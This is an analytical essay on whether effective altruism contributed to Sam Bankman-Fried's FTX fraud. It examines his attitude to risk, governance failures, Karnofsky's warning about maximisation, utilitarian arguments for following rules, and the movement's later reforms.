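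He may have meant something narrower. Piper had been asking about his earlier statements that there are moral limits on what a person may do for the greater good. Readers in the EA Forum discussion *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* pointed out that the "front" could have been his professed respect for those limits. If so, he was confirming what Ellison later told the court. This seems the more natural reading, but the messages are poor evidence either way. Bankman-Fried said afterwards that he had not meant them to be public, which might suggest he was being candid. But Piper replied that he knew she was a journalist and had answered an email from her Vox account saying she was writing about their conversation. Bankman-Fried also told her that each step had seemed reasonable until he added them all up, but this account is hard to trust because Kaplan later found that he had lied under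 oath.

Before FTX existed, however, someone shared on Facebook an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that people are too fallible to break moral rules whenever their calculations favour it, even if only results matter. Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious and asked why anyone would share it. On Clearer Thinking, MacAskill recalled the comment as evidence that Bankman-Fried knew the standard utilitarian case for following rules. He probably did, but many people accept that others should not trust their own calculations and make an exception for themselves. Everyone who knew Bankman-Fried seems to agree that he was very sure of his own judgement.

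It is also unclear whose benefit Bankman-Fried was trying to maximise. Kaplan called the coin flip "a leitmotif" of his view of the whole case, but Axios reported that he also said expected value could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis. He did not accept that the motive was charitable. Fortune (2024) reports him saying that Bankman-Fried wanted to be hugely influential in politics, where he had donated more than $93 million. A selfish person can calculate expected values too, so Kaplan's account of the crime does not require effective altruism.

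However, if Bankman-Fried sincerely believed that a donor's next billion does almost as much good as the last, his plan to give his money away removed one of the usual reasons to stop gambling once rich. MacAskill, who knew him for a decade, thinks he was sincere, and says that otherwise his interest in effective altruism was an extraordinarily long con that began before the movement was popular. But a desire for power also has no obvious limit, and could have led to the same bets.

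MacAskill concedes that effective altruism might have contributed indirectly in two ways. One is moral licensing, a proposed effect in which doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad. He is unsure how well the experiments replicate, and there is no direct evidence that it happened to Bankman-Fried. The other is that Bankman-Fried paid too little attention to what could go wrong. This explanation has more support, although "inattention" may understate what happened in 2021, when Bankman-Fried asked for an analysis of the downside and then disregarded it.

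Some critics go much further. Verdict's *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023) argues that someone who thinks humanity's survival could depend on his trading fund might not be much troubled by misusing customers' money. To such a person, the fraud would be "a feature", not a mistake. This explains how a sincere altruist could commit fraud, but it does not show that Bankman-Fried did so for that reason. The financial journalist David Morris makes the case at greater length in *Stealing the Future* (2025), which blames effective altruism for teaching Bankman-Fried that the end justifies the means.

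In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, a review of Morris's book, Beck (2026) argues that Morris does not show effective altruism to have been the dominant influence on Bankman-Fried. Beck thinks a gambler's personality may explain as much. He compares Bankman-Fried with Elizabeth Holmes, who is in prison for fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos. Holmes also believed her company would benefit the world, but she was not an effective altruist. Beck considers Bankman-Fried's speech at his sentencing to be Morris's strongest evidence, but still weak. In it, Bankman-Fried mostly argued that FTX had always had enough money to pay its customers, which is a claim about its accounts, not about whether good ends justify theft.

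### Success, poor oversight and a possible lack of guilt

MacAskill's explanation puts more weight on how the companies were run. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he writes that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. At Alameda, Ellison's analysis went to Bankman-Fried, who wanted to make the investments, whereas a better-run company would have sent it to someone with the power to block them. Poor governance helps to explain why the fraud lasted so long and grew so large. It does not explain why Bankman-Fried wanted to take those risks, so this explanation is compatible with one based on his outlook.

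A risk-neutral outlook can also produce hubris in the people for whom it happens to work. MacAskill told Greenberg that Alameda probably deserved to fail early on, and that Bankman-Fried was "corrupted by his own success". His gambles kept paying off, and he stopped listening to people who disagreed with him. We should expect this to happen to a few people who bet recklessly. If 1,000 traders each stake everything on five even bets in a row, about 31 will win all five. Many of those 31 will believe they have a special talent, and such winners are the ones who go on to control billions of dollars.

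Another of Greenberg's hypotheses, based partly on interviews with people who knew Bankman-Fried, is that Bankman-Fried may have "deficient affective experience", meaning little or no ability to feel emotional empathy or guilt. A person like that can still believe that suffering is bad and try to prevent it, but lacks two of the feelings that stop most people from harming others. Greenberg treats this as a risk factor, not a full explanation. He suggested on the podcast that certain traits might make someone in a powerful position five or ten times as likely to commit a large fraud.

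Greenberg's evidence includes private writings in which Bankman-Fried called his own empathy fake and said he did not feel pleasure, love or pride. Constance Wang, FTX's chief operating officer, spent weeks trying to understand the collapse and concluded that he had "absolutely zero empathy". But several of these statements describe a lack of pleasure as much as a lack of concern for others. The New Statesman, reviewing Michael Lewis's biography of Bankman-Fried, links them to long-standing depression and an inability to experience pleasure. MacAskill adds autism and medication for attention problems as other possible causes of flat emotions. He regards Greenberg's idea as a "maybe", and points out that the most persuasive evidence for it is the fraud itself. It would be circular to diagnose the trait from the fraud and then use it to explain the fraud.

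A theory about one man's emotions also doesn't explain why the colleagues of his who pleaded guilty took part. MacAskill says he has heard no similar complaints about Ellison, Gary Wang or Nishad Singh, and that people consistently describe Singh as kind, thoughtful and honest. Ellison's testimony suggests that she gradually adopted Bankman-Fried's outlook. A simpler explanation is that she did what he wanted, since she also testified that she always deferred to him in the end on major decisions. Employees at many other companies have committed fraud for their bosses without being influenced by utilitarianism.

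### What did effective altruism supply?

No one seriously disputes that effective altruism helped Bankman-Fried get started, and without the movement's lenders and recruits, Alameda might not have existed. This does not make the movement responsible for the fraud, any more than it makes his university responsible. It is harder to say whether people in the movement trusted him when they had reason not to.

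The main warning came in early 2018, when Alameda was losing money. A group of senior staff told Bankman-Fried that they wanted to buy him out and would leave if he refused. He refused, and they left. MacAskill writes that they described him as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down, and now calls this "absolutely a foreshadowing" of what happened later.

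It is less clear how much the dispute was about honesty. A commenter on MacAskill's post quoted a document from the time, first reported by Time magazine, which accused Bankman-Fried of misreporting numbers and said he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Lewis's book describes a quarrel over about $4 million that had gone missing and over whether to tell investors. One of the people who resigned replied that the agenda for their final meeting with Bankman-Fried did not mention failing to tell investors about the missing money. MacAskill's summary covers only bad management and excessive risk. Another commenter asked why, since Time had reported that people took ethical concerns directly to MacAskill.

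By 2021 the warning seemed much less credible. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, and instead Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire backed by leading venture capital firms. Some of those who left began trading on FTX, and one wrote in 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat". Conceding was a mistake in reasoning as well as in judging character. They had accused him of taking reckless risks, which sometimes succeed, so his success was only weak evidence that they were wrong. Another commenter suggested a less innocent reason, that people who stayed close to FTX also kept their access to its money.

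Even the sceptics did not foresee the crime. In November 2021 one commenter put the chance of FTX customers losing their money at 10 per cent per year, and lowered this to 5 per cent the following March. The commenter was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud. Professional investors with no connection to effective altruism missed it too. It is therefore hard to say that the movement's trust in Bankman-Fried was decisive, although it probably made him look safer than he was. Several of the people who walked out in 2018 were effective altruists, which suggests that the movement's ideas do not lead everyone to act in the same way.

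A different argument in the same discussion is meant to show a link from numbers alone. Its author claims that effective altruists have committed more than 10 per cent of the largest financial frauds in history, although they make up about a millionth of the world's population and run less than 0.1 per cent of its start-ups. This seems striking at first, because if effective altruists ran 0.1 per cent of start-ups and were no more dishonest than anyone else, the chance that one of them would be behind at least one of the ten largest frauds would be only about 1 per cent.

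But the percentage depends almost entirely on FTX, and the author chose which group to count after learning who had committed the fraud. Bankman-Fried was also a vegan, an MIT physics graduate and a former Jane Street trader, and the same method would make Jane Street look even more suspicious than effective altruism. Start-ups are also the wrong comparison, because hardly any of them hold billions of dollars of other people's money. The author mentions several other crypto-related crimes in and around the movement. These would be better evidence if someone listed the companies that effective altruists have founded, whatever their size, and compared their record with that of similar firms in the same industries.

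## Is maximising itself dangerous, or only doing it badly?

Whatever drove Bankman-Fried, a movement that urges people to do the most good they can might encourage someone else to act as he did. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, was worried about this before FTX failed. He posted *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* on the EA Forum on 2 September 2022, two months before the collapse.

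### Karnofsky's warning

Karnofsky came to think EA's core idea was open to criticism, having long believed that critics should aim only at the community because hardly anyone could object to doing the most good possible. Anyone who maximises one quantity sets everything else aside for it, which is a terrible plan unless they have chosen the right quantity. EA maximises the good people do, which effective altruists cannot define or measure and do not agree about. Some of them think the long-run future is better the more people it contains, and others think almost the opposite. Following the core idea therefore constantly tempts people into trouble and does little to help them avoid it. Moderation has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the good judgement and mixed values of the people who join.

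One of Karnofsky's examples is honesty. Suppose 80 per cent of the utilitarians in EA conclude that utilitarianism requires honesty, and 20 per cent conclude that it doesn't. He thought this would produce a community with noticeably low integrity. That is plausible, because if one person in five is willing to deceive, a randomly chosen team of five has a 67 per cent chance of including at least one such person. The others may then behave worse too, because honesty works best where most people practise it.

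In September 2022 he believed that EA had mostly escaped these problems. Most effective altruists he knew talked like maximisers but lived fairly normal lives, with an unusual job, unusually large donations and perhaps a vegan diet. After the collapse, he wrote on the Forum that he would keep most of the essay but make that part less reassuring. He also admitted that he had been growing less cautious before the collapse, partly because people around FTX seemed to be doing well without much caution.

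One reader of the essay replied that most of the pressure on effective altruists is towards moderation, because they want other people to like them, grew up with ordinary morality, and don't want to embarrass the movement. This is probably true of most of them. But these pressures work best on people who spend time with others who disagree with them, and Bankman-Fried lived in the Bahamas among his own employees.

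Another Forum writer denied that EA is about maximising in the sense Karnofsky feared. Under William MacAskill's definition, EA means working out how to do the most good "with a given unit of resources", and then merely trying to improve the world. Someone can set aside a tenth of their income, maximise with that, and live as they like on the rest. This limits how much the movement demands, but not how a donor gets the money.

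### What the last few per cent cost

Toby Ord, who helped to found the movement, suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023 that we aim to do most of the good we can instead of the most good. He compared maximising to competitive swimming. A swimmer can train hard and still have friends, a career and good health, but to cut the last fraction of a second off a race time, they have to give up all of these and may start to consider steroids.

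We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how hard someone pushes towards a goal, and let their success by their own measure be 100 × (1 − (1 − x)²). They score 96 at x = 0.8 and 100 at x = 1. Suppose that pushing also does 50x points of damage to other things that matter. Going from 0.8 to 1 then gains 4 points of success but adds 10 points of damage. The best stopping point is x = 0.75, where another small step would add as much damage as success. The success curve is flat near its peak, so the last steps gain very little, while the damage to what the measure leaves out keeps growing.

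The case for stopping short of the maximum is weaker when the best option is far better than the next best, because stopping short then loses most of the good. Defenders of maximising say that charity is often like this. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job...?* estimates, from a 2016 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, that a dollar does about four times as much good at the Against Malaria Foundation as at GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. A donor can switch from GiveDirectly to the Against Malaria Foundation without lying or breaking a promise, so maximising seems much safer when choosing between charities than when choosing how to raise the money.

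### Would a good maximiser avoid the pitfalls?

Karnofsky expected the awkward reply that maximising itself is not at fault, and he discussed it in an appendix. According to this reply, if dishonesty and bitter division reduce whatever we should be maximising, then anyone maximising properly will avoid them. If they don't reduce it, perhaps they are fine after all.

Part of his answer is that honesty is good in itself as well as useful, and that he would have trouble accepting a case for dishonesty even if the reasoning seemed good. But a maximiser can accept that honesty is good in itself and add it to the things worth maximising. Someone who maximises honesty will tell one lie to prevent five. Ruling out that lie requires a side constraint, a moral limit that holds even when breaking it seems to bring better results. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point about rights in 1974.

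Karnofsky's other, stronger answer is that promoting a goal can make it harder to achieve. Telling an insomniac to get as much sleep as possible, for example, may keep them awake. Similarly, one can consistently believe that dishonesty makes the world worse and that a movement devoted to making the world as good as possible will produce more dishonesty. This answers the dilemma, but only by conceding that maximising would be harmless if people could do it properly. His claim is then about what happens when large numbers of people try. A maximiser could accept all of this and conclude that the movement should talk less about maximising.

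Three months before Karnofsky's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2022) argued that this kind of concession is not so harmless. He described a habit he called "EA judo". When a critic says that effective altruists are doing the wrong thing, they reply that finding out what does the most good is the whole point of EA, so the criticism only makes it stronger. Nielsen thought this reply was often fair, but he compared it to communists and libertarians who say that each failure was not a true test of their ideas. He argued that an idea that keeps going wrong in practice does not work in principle either.

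Philosophers debated this question after the collapse in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022). The post quotes Eric Schliesser of the University of Amsterdam, who holds that utilitarians never count their own theory among the risks. He says that when it leads to disasters such as coercive eugenics, they blame misguided followers or false beliefs. Justin Weinberg, who edits the site, answered that other theories also have bad results in practice, citing people who have murdered unbelievers in God's name. Another commenter, Nicolas Delon, pointed out that utilitarians have historically opposed slavery more firmly than Kant did.

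Nielsen's test is a good one, but it requires a pattern of cases, and FTX is only one. Nobody in these exchanges compared how often followers of different moral theories do serious harm. Without that comparison, Schliesser's list of disasters can't show that utilitarianism is worse than its rivals, though it does give utilitarians good reason to check whether it is.

### The maximiser's case for following rules

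Since the nineteenth century, utilitarians have been answering the charge that their theory permits lying and stealing. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill replied to critics who said that nobody has time to work out the consequences of every act. He argued that humanity has had its whole history to learn which kinds of act tend to do harm, and that people should rely on this knowledge, as sailors rely on an almanac instead of calculating the positions of the stars at sea. He also argued that even a useful lie weakens people's trust in each other's word, on which much of their wellbeing depends. Henry Sidgwick, another early utilitarian, thought that happiness was the only ultimate good, but he still recommended pursuing virtue, truth and freedom for their own sakes, because people who do so end up happier.

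Philosophers now call this position sophisticated consequentialism. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a psychological argument for it in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), the essay that Bankman-Fried dismissed as obvious. Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved a tendency to believe they are seizing power for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for their own. The belief is sincere, so examining their motives does not help. People most convinced that their cause justifies cheating are therefore poor judges of whether it does. A being without this flaw could perhaps break a rule safely whenever the results were better, but humans should keep to the rule even when breaking it seems to help everyone.

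Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, made this point more precise in the Daily Nous discussion. If nearly everyone who has felt sure that a fraud was worth committing was wrong, then feeling sure is weak evidence of being right, and the fraud has negative expected value after all. Suppose again that a fraud brings a gain of 1 if it works and a loss of 10 if it fails, and that such people are right one time in twenty. The expected value is (0.05 × 1) − (0.95 × 10) = −9.45. Someone who reasons this way is still maximising, but includes their own unreliability in the calculation.

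This reply is weak because it still depends on a calculation. With the same odds and the same loss, the fraud becomes worthwhile once the gain exceeds 190, and someone who thinks humanity's future is at stake can easily imagine a gain that large. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had asked what happens to his rule when the consequences grow very large. The best answer is that the possible loss grows too. If a movement is protecting humanity's future, a scandal that ruins its reputation and finances damages that future. Most frauds are therefore probably a bad bet even when the stakes are enormous, but this reasoning does not make them forbidden.

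### A theory that tells people not to use it

If utilitarians should not think like utilitarians, it is unclear who should. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick argued that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Bernard Williams called the result "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. A small elite understands the true theory and governs everyone else, who follow simple rules without knowing why. Williams objected to the elitism. He also doubted that one person could sincerely value honesty in daily life and regard it as a useful device when doing philosophy.

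In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a theory can be true even if it is self-effacing, meaning that it tells people to believe some other theory instead. If a demon made everyone who believed the true theory suffer for it, the theory would still be true. This seems logically right, but it is little help to a movement that has to decide what to teach. The movement can't honestly teach rules as absolute if its leaders think they are only useful.

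A Daily Nous commenter called Billy made a similar objection from experience. After a rejection, he had told himself that he was better off without the other person. This worked for a minute or so, until he remembered that he didn't believe it. He doubted that people could treat honesty as important in itself while believing it was only a means. Chappell replied that they needn't pretend, because they can regard honesty as a means and still have very strong reasons never to abandon it.

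Chappell's version avoids both the secrecy and the self-deception, but it can't restrain someone who thinks he is an exception, because it depends on each person's estimate of their own reliability. Side constraints don't depend on that estimate, which is an advantage, but people get round them too, as when someone who would never steal persuades himself that he is only borrowing.

### Had the movement warned against this?

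In the week of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that EA had stressed honesty, integrity and common-sense moral limits for years. He said that anyone in the movement who was thinking clearly should "strongly oppose" the idea that the ends justify the means, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened. As evidence of EA's emphasis on these limits, MacAskill cited passages in his own and Ord's books, the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles and Karnofsky's essay. Karnofsky's essay was an odd choice, because it argued that EA's core ideas do not contain enough such limits.

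The earlier record mostly supports MacAskill. His academic definition of EA, quoted in *Definition of EA* (2018), states that effective altruism "does not claim" that people may break side constraints for the greater good. In their guide to harmful jobs, first published by 80,000 Hours in June 2017, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd advise against seriously harmful careers even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. By the time FTX failed, the guide's example of harm that no donation can excuse was a banker who commits fraud.

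But these warnings had gaps. Saying that EA does not claim people may break moral limits is weaker than saying that they may not break them. The definition also leaves out integrity, which is listed separately among the community's values. MacAskill (2013), in *Doing Harm Through Law?*, had also defended taking a job that does harm in order to donate the salary. In his example, a lawyer helps drug companies block cheap generic medicines. The harm is an unintended side effect, someone else would otherwise do the same work, and her donations may do far more good. He compared her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

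MacAskill's argument about lucrative careers does not excuse what happened at FTX, because he distinguished harm that is a side effect from harm that is the means to an end, and at FTX taking customers' money was the means. But readers did learn from the argument to ask whether the benefits were large enough to justify the harm. A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog complained that MacAskill gave the harms of lucrative careers too little weight because he assumed that someone else would cause them anyway.

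The 80,000 Hours guide offers a rough impression that many ethicists would allow a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, and that those closer to consequentialism might accept 10 times. It also estimates that a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation does 80 times as much good as a dollar given to a random American. Someone who stole from Americans to buy malaria nets could therefore claim a ratio of about 80 to 1, which is more than enough on the looser standard. The guide would reject this argument, because it also tells readers to count hidden harms, distrust their own estimates of the benefits and be highly confident before relying on any such ratio. The current version, revised after the collapse, explicitly rules out fraud and theft by people who are earning to give. Still, a clever reader who trusted his own estimates could have found a loophole in the guide's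 reasoning.

Weinberg doubted that MacAskill fully believed in the limits he was citing. MacAskill writes in his recent book that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even for the best outcome, and Weinberg thought any moral philosopher could quickly find counterexamples to so simple a rule. Weinberg concluded that EA is close to utilitarianism in practice, whatever its definition allows. Thomas Hurka, another philosopher in the discussion, saw no reason it had to be. In the 1972 article on famine that inspired the movement, Peter Singer asked people to prevent suffering only when they can do so without doing something wrong in itself. A person can accept both very demanding duties to help strangers and firm limits on how to do it. Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher involved in EA, said most effective altruists he knew held roughly that view.

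Avram Hiller thought that talk of rules missed part of the problem. Classical utilitarians are neutral about risk, weigh everyone's interests equally and refuse to ignore tiny probabilities. He argued that they should either give up at least one of these commitments or accept that FTX was a reasonable gamble that happened to fail. His challenge is useful because even an honest founder with the same attitude to risk could have bankrupted the movement's largest new donor.

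### What MacAskill and the movement changed

By 2024 MacAskill was more critical of his own part. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, he says he had treated the confusion between EA and naive utilitarianism as other people's mistake, and his reply to it as an afterthought. He now wants to present EA as one part of morality. Utilitarianism is only one plausible view among many, so people who are unsure which view is right should also respect ordinary moral prohibitions. Few philosophers would dispute the premise. In a survey of 931 philosophers that 80,000 Hours cites, only 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

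The conclusion is less secure, because it depends on how people combine the theories. Suppose someone is split evenly between a theory on which a fraud is worth −100 and one on which it is worth +1,000. The average is +450, so the theory with the bigger numbers determines the result, which is the problem Beckstead and Thomas identified for reckless theories. MacAskill says moral uncertainty leads to a concern for consequences, especially for the long-run future, together with side constraints. That position is sensible, but he can't reach it by averaging alone.

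His other lessons are more practical. He rejects "EA exceptionalism" and says we should assume effective altruists are about as likely to commit crimes as other people of their background. Before he agreed to advise the Future Fund, he asked a successful crypto investor about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." He now thinks a company's governance predicts its leaders' behaviour better than their reputation for kindness does.

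On decentralisation, he regrets having been at the same time a trustee of a leading EA charity, an adviser to Bankman-Fried's fund and the movement's best-known advocate, because each role made the others harder after the collapse. But he has also come to think the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) should take charge of the movement. Some commenters agreed that somebody should, because otherwise everyone waits for someone else to act in a crisis.

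MacAskill also suggested that effective altruists should now be stricter than other people about ordinary moral rules. If everyone else drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, effective altruists should drive at 30. One commenter thought this was the wrong lesson, because most effective altruists had been driving at 35 while Bankman-Fried was doing 60, and the people who saw him had not stopped him. On this view, the movement needs members who will confront a powerful colleague more than members who are scrupulous themselves. The 2018 dispute at Alameda supports the commenter, since several people did object to how Bankman-Fried ran the firm, and their objections made little difference once he was rich.

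MacAskill had seen part of this problem by 2017, when he wrote in *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* (MacAskill, 2017) that social movements normally fail and that EA had very few mechanisms for dealing with people who represented it harmfully. CEA described its checks on donors in early 2021, but commenters could not tell whether it checked larger gifts more carefully.

The clearest changes since then have been legal and organisational. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. In December 2023 it agreed to pay about $26.8 million to the FTX bankruptcy estate, and it decided to split its projects into separate organisations. This spreads the legal and financial risk, although a few large funders still support much of the movement. Some Forum users wanted a broader public inquiry into what EA's leaders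 had known about Bankman-Fried.

The movement's account of its own ideas has changed less. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), CEA's new chief executive, Zach Robinson, said that the value of EA lies in asking how best to help others and in the tools for answering that question. His four core principles are sensitivity to scale, impartiality, open-minded truth-seeking and awareness of trade-offs. He called integrity extremely important but left it off the list because it is less distinctive of EA. Leaving it off is reasonable in a description of what makes the movement unusual, but it keeps the main protection against bad maximising outside the movement's core ideas, as Karnofsky found in 2022.

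In October 2025 MacAskill published a proposal arguing that EA, which some people now regarded as a fading movement, should instead help society through the arrival of very advanced AI. Forum posts were still linking to Karnofsky's warning in early 2026, including one on the dangers of ideological fanaticism and another entitled "Giving up on EA after 13 years".
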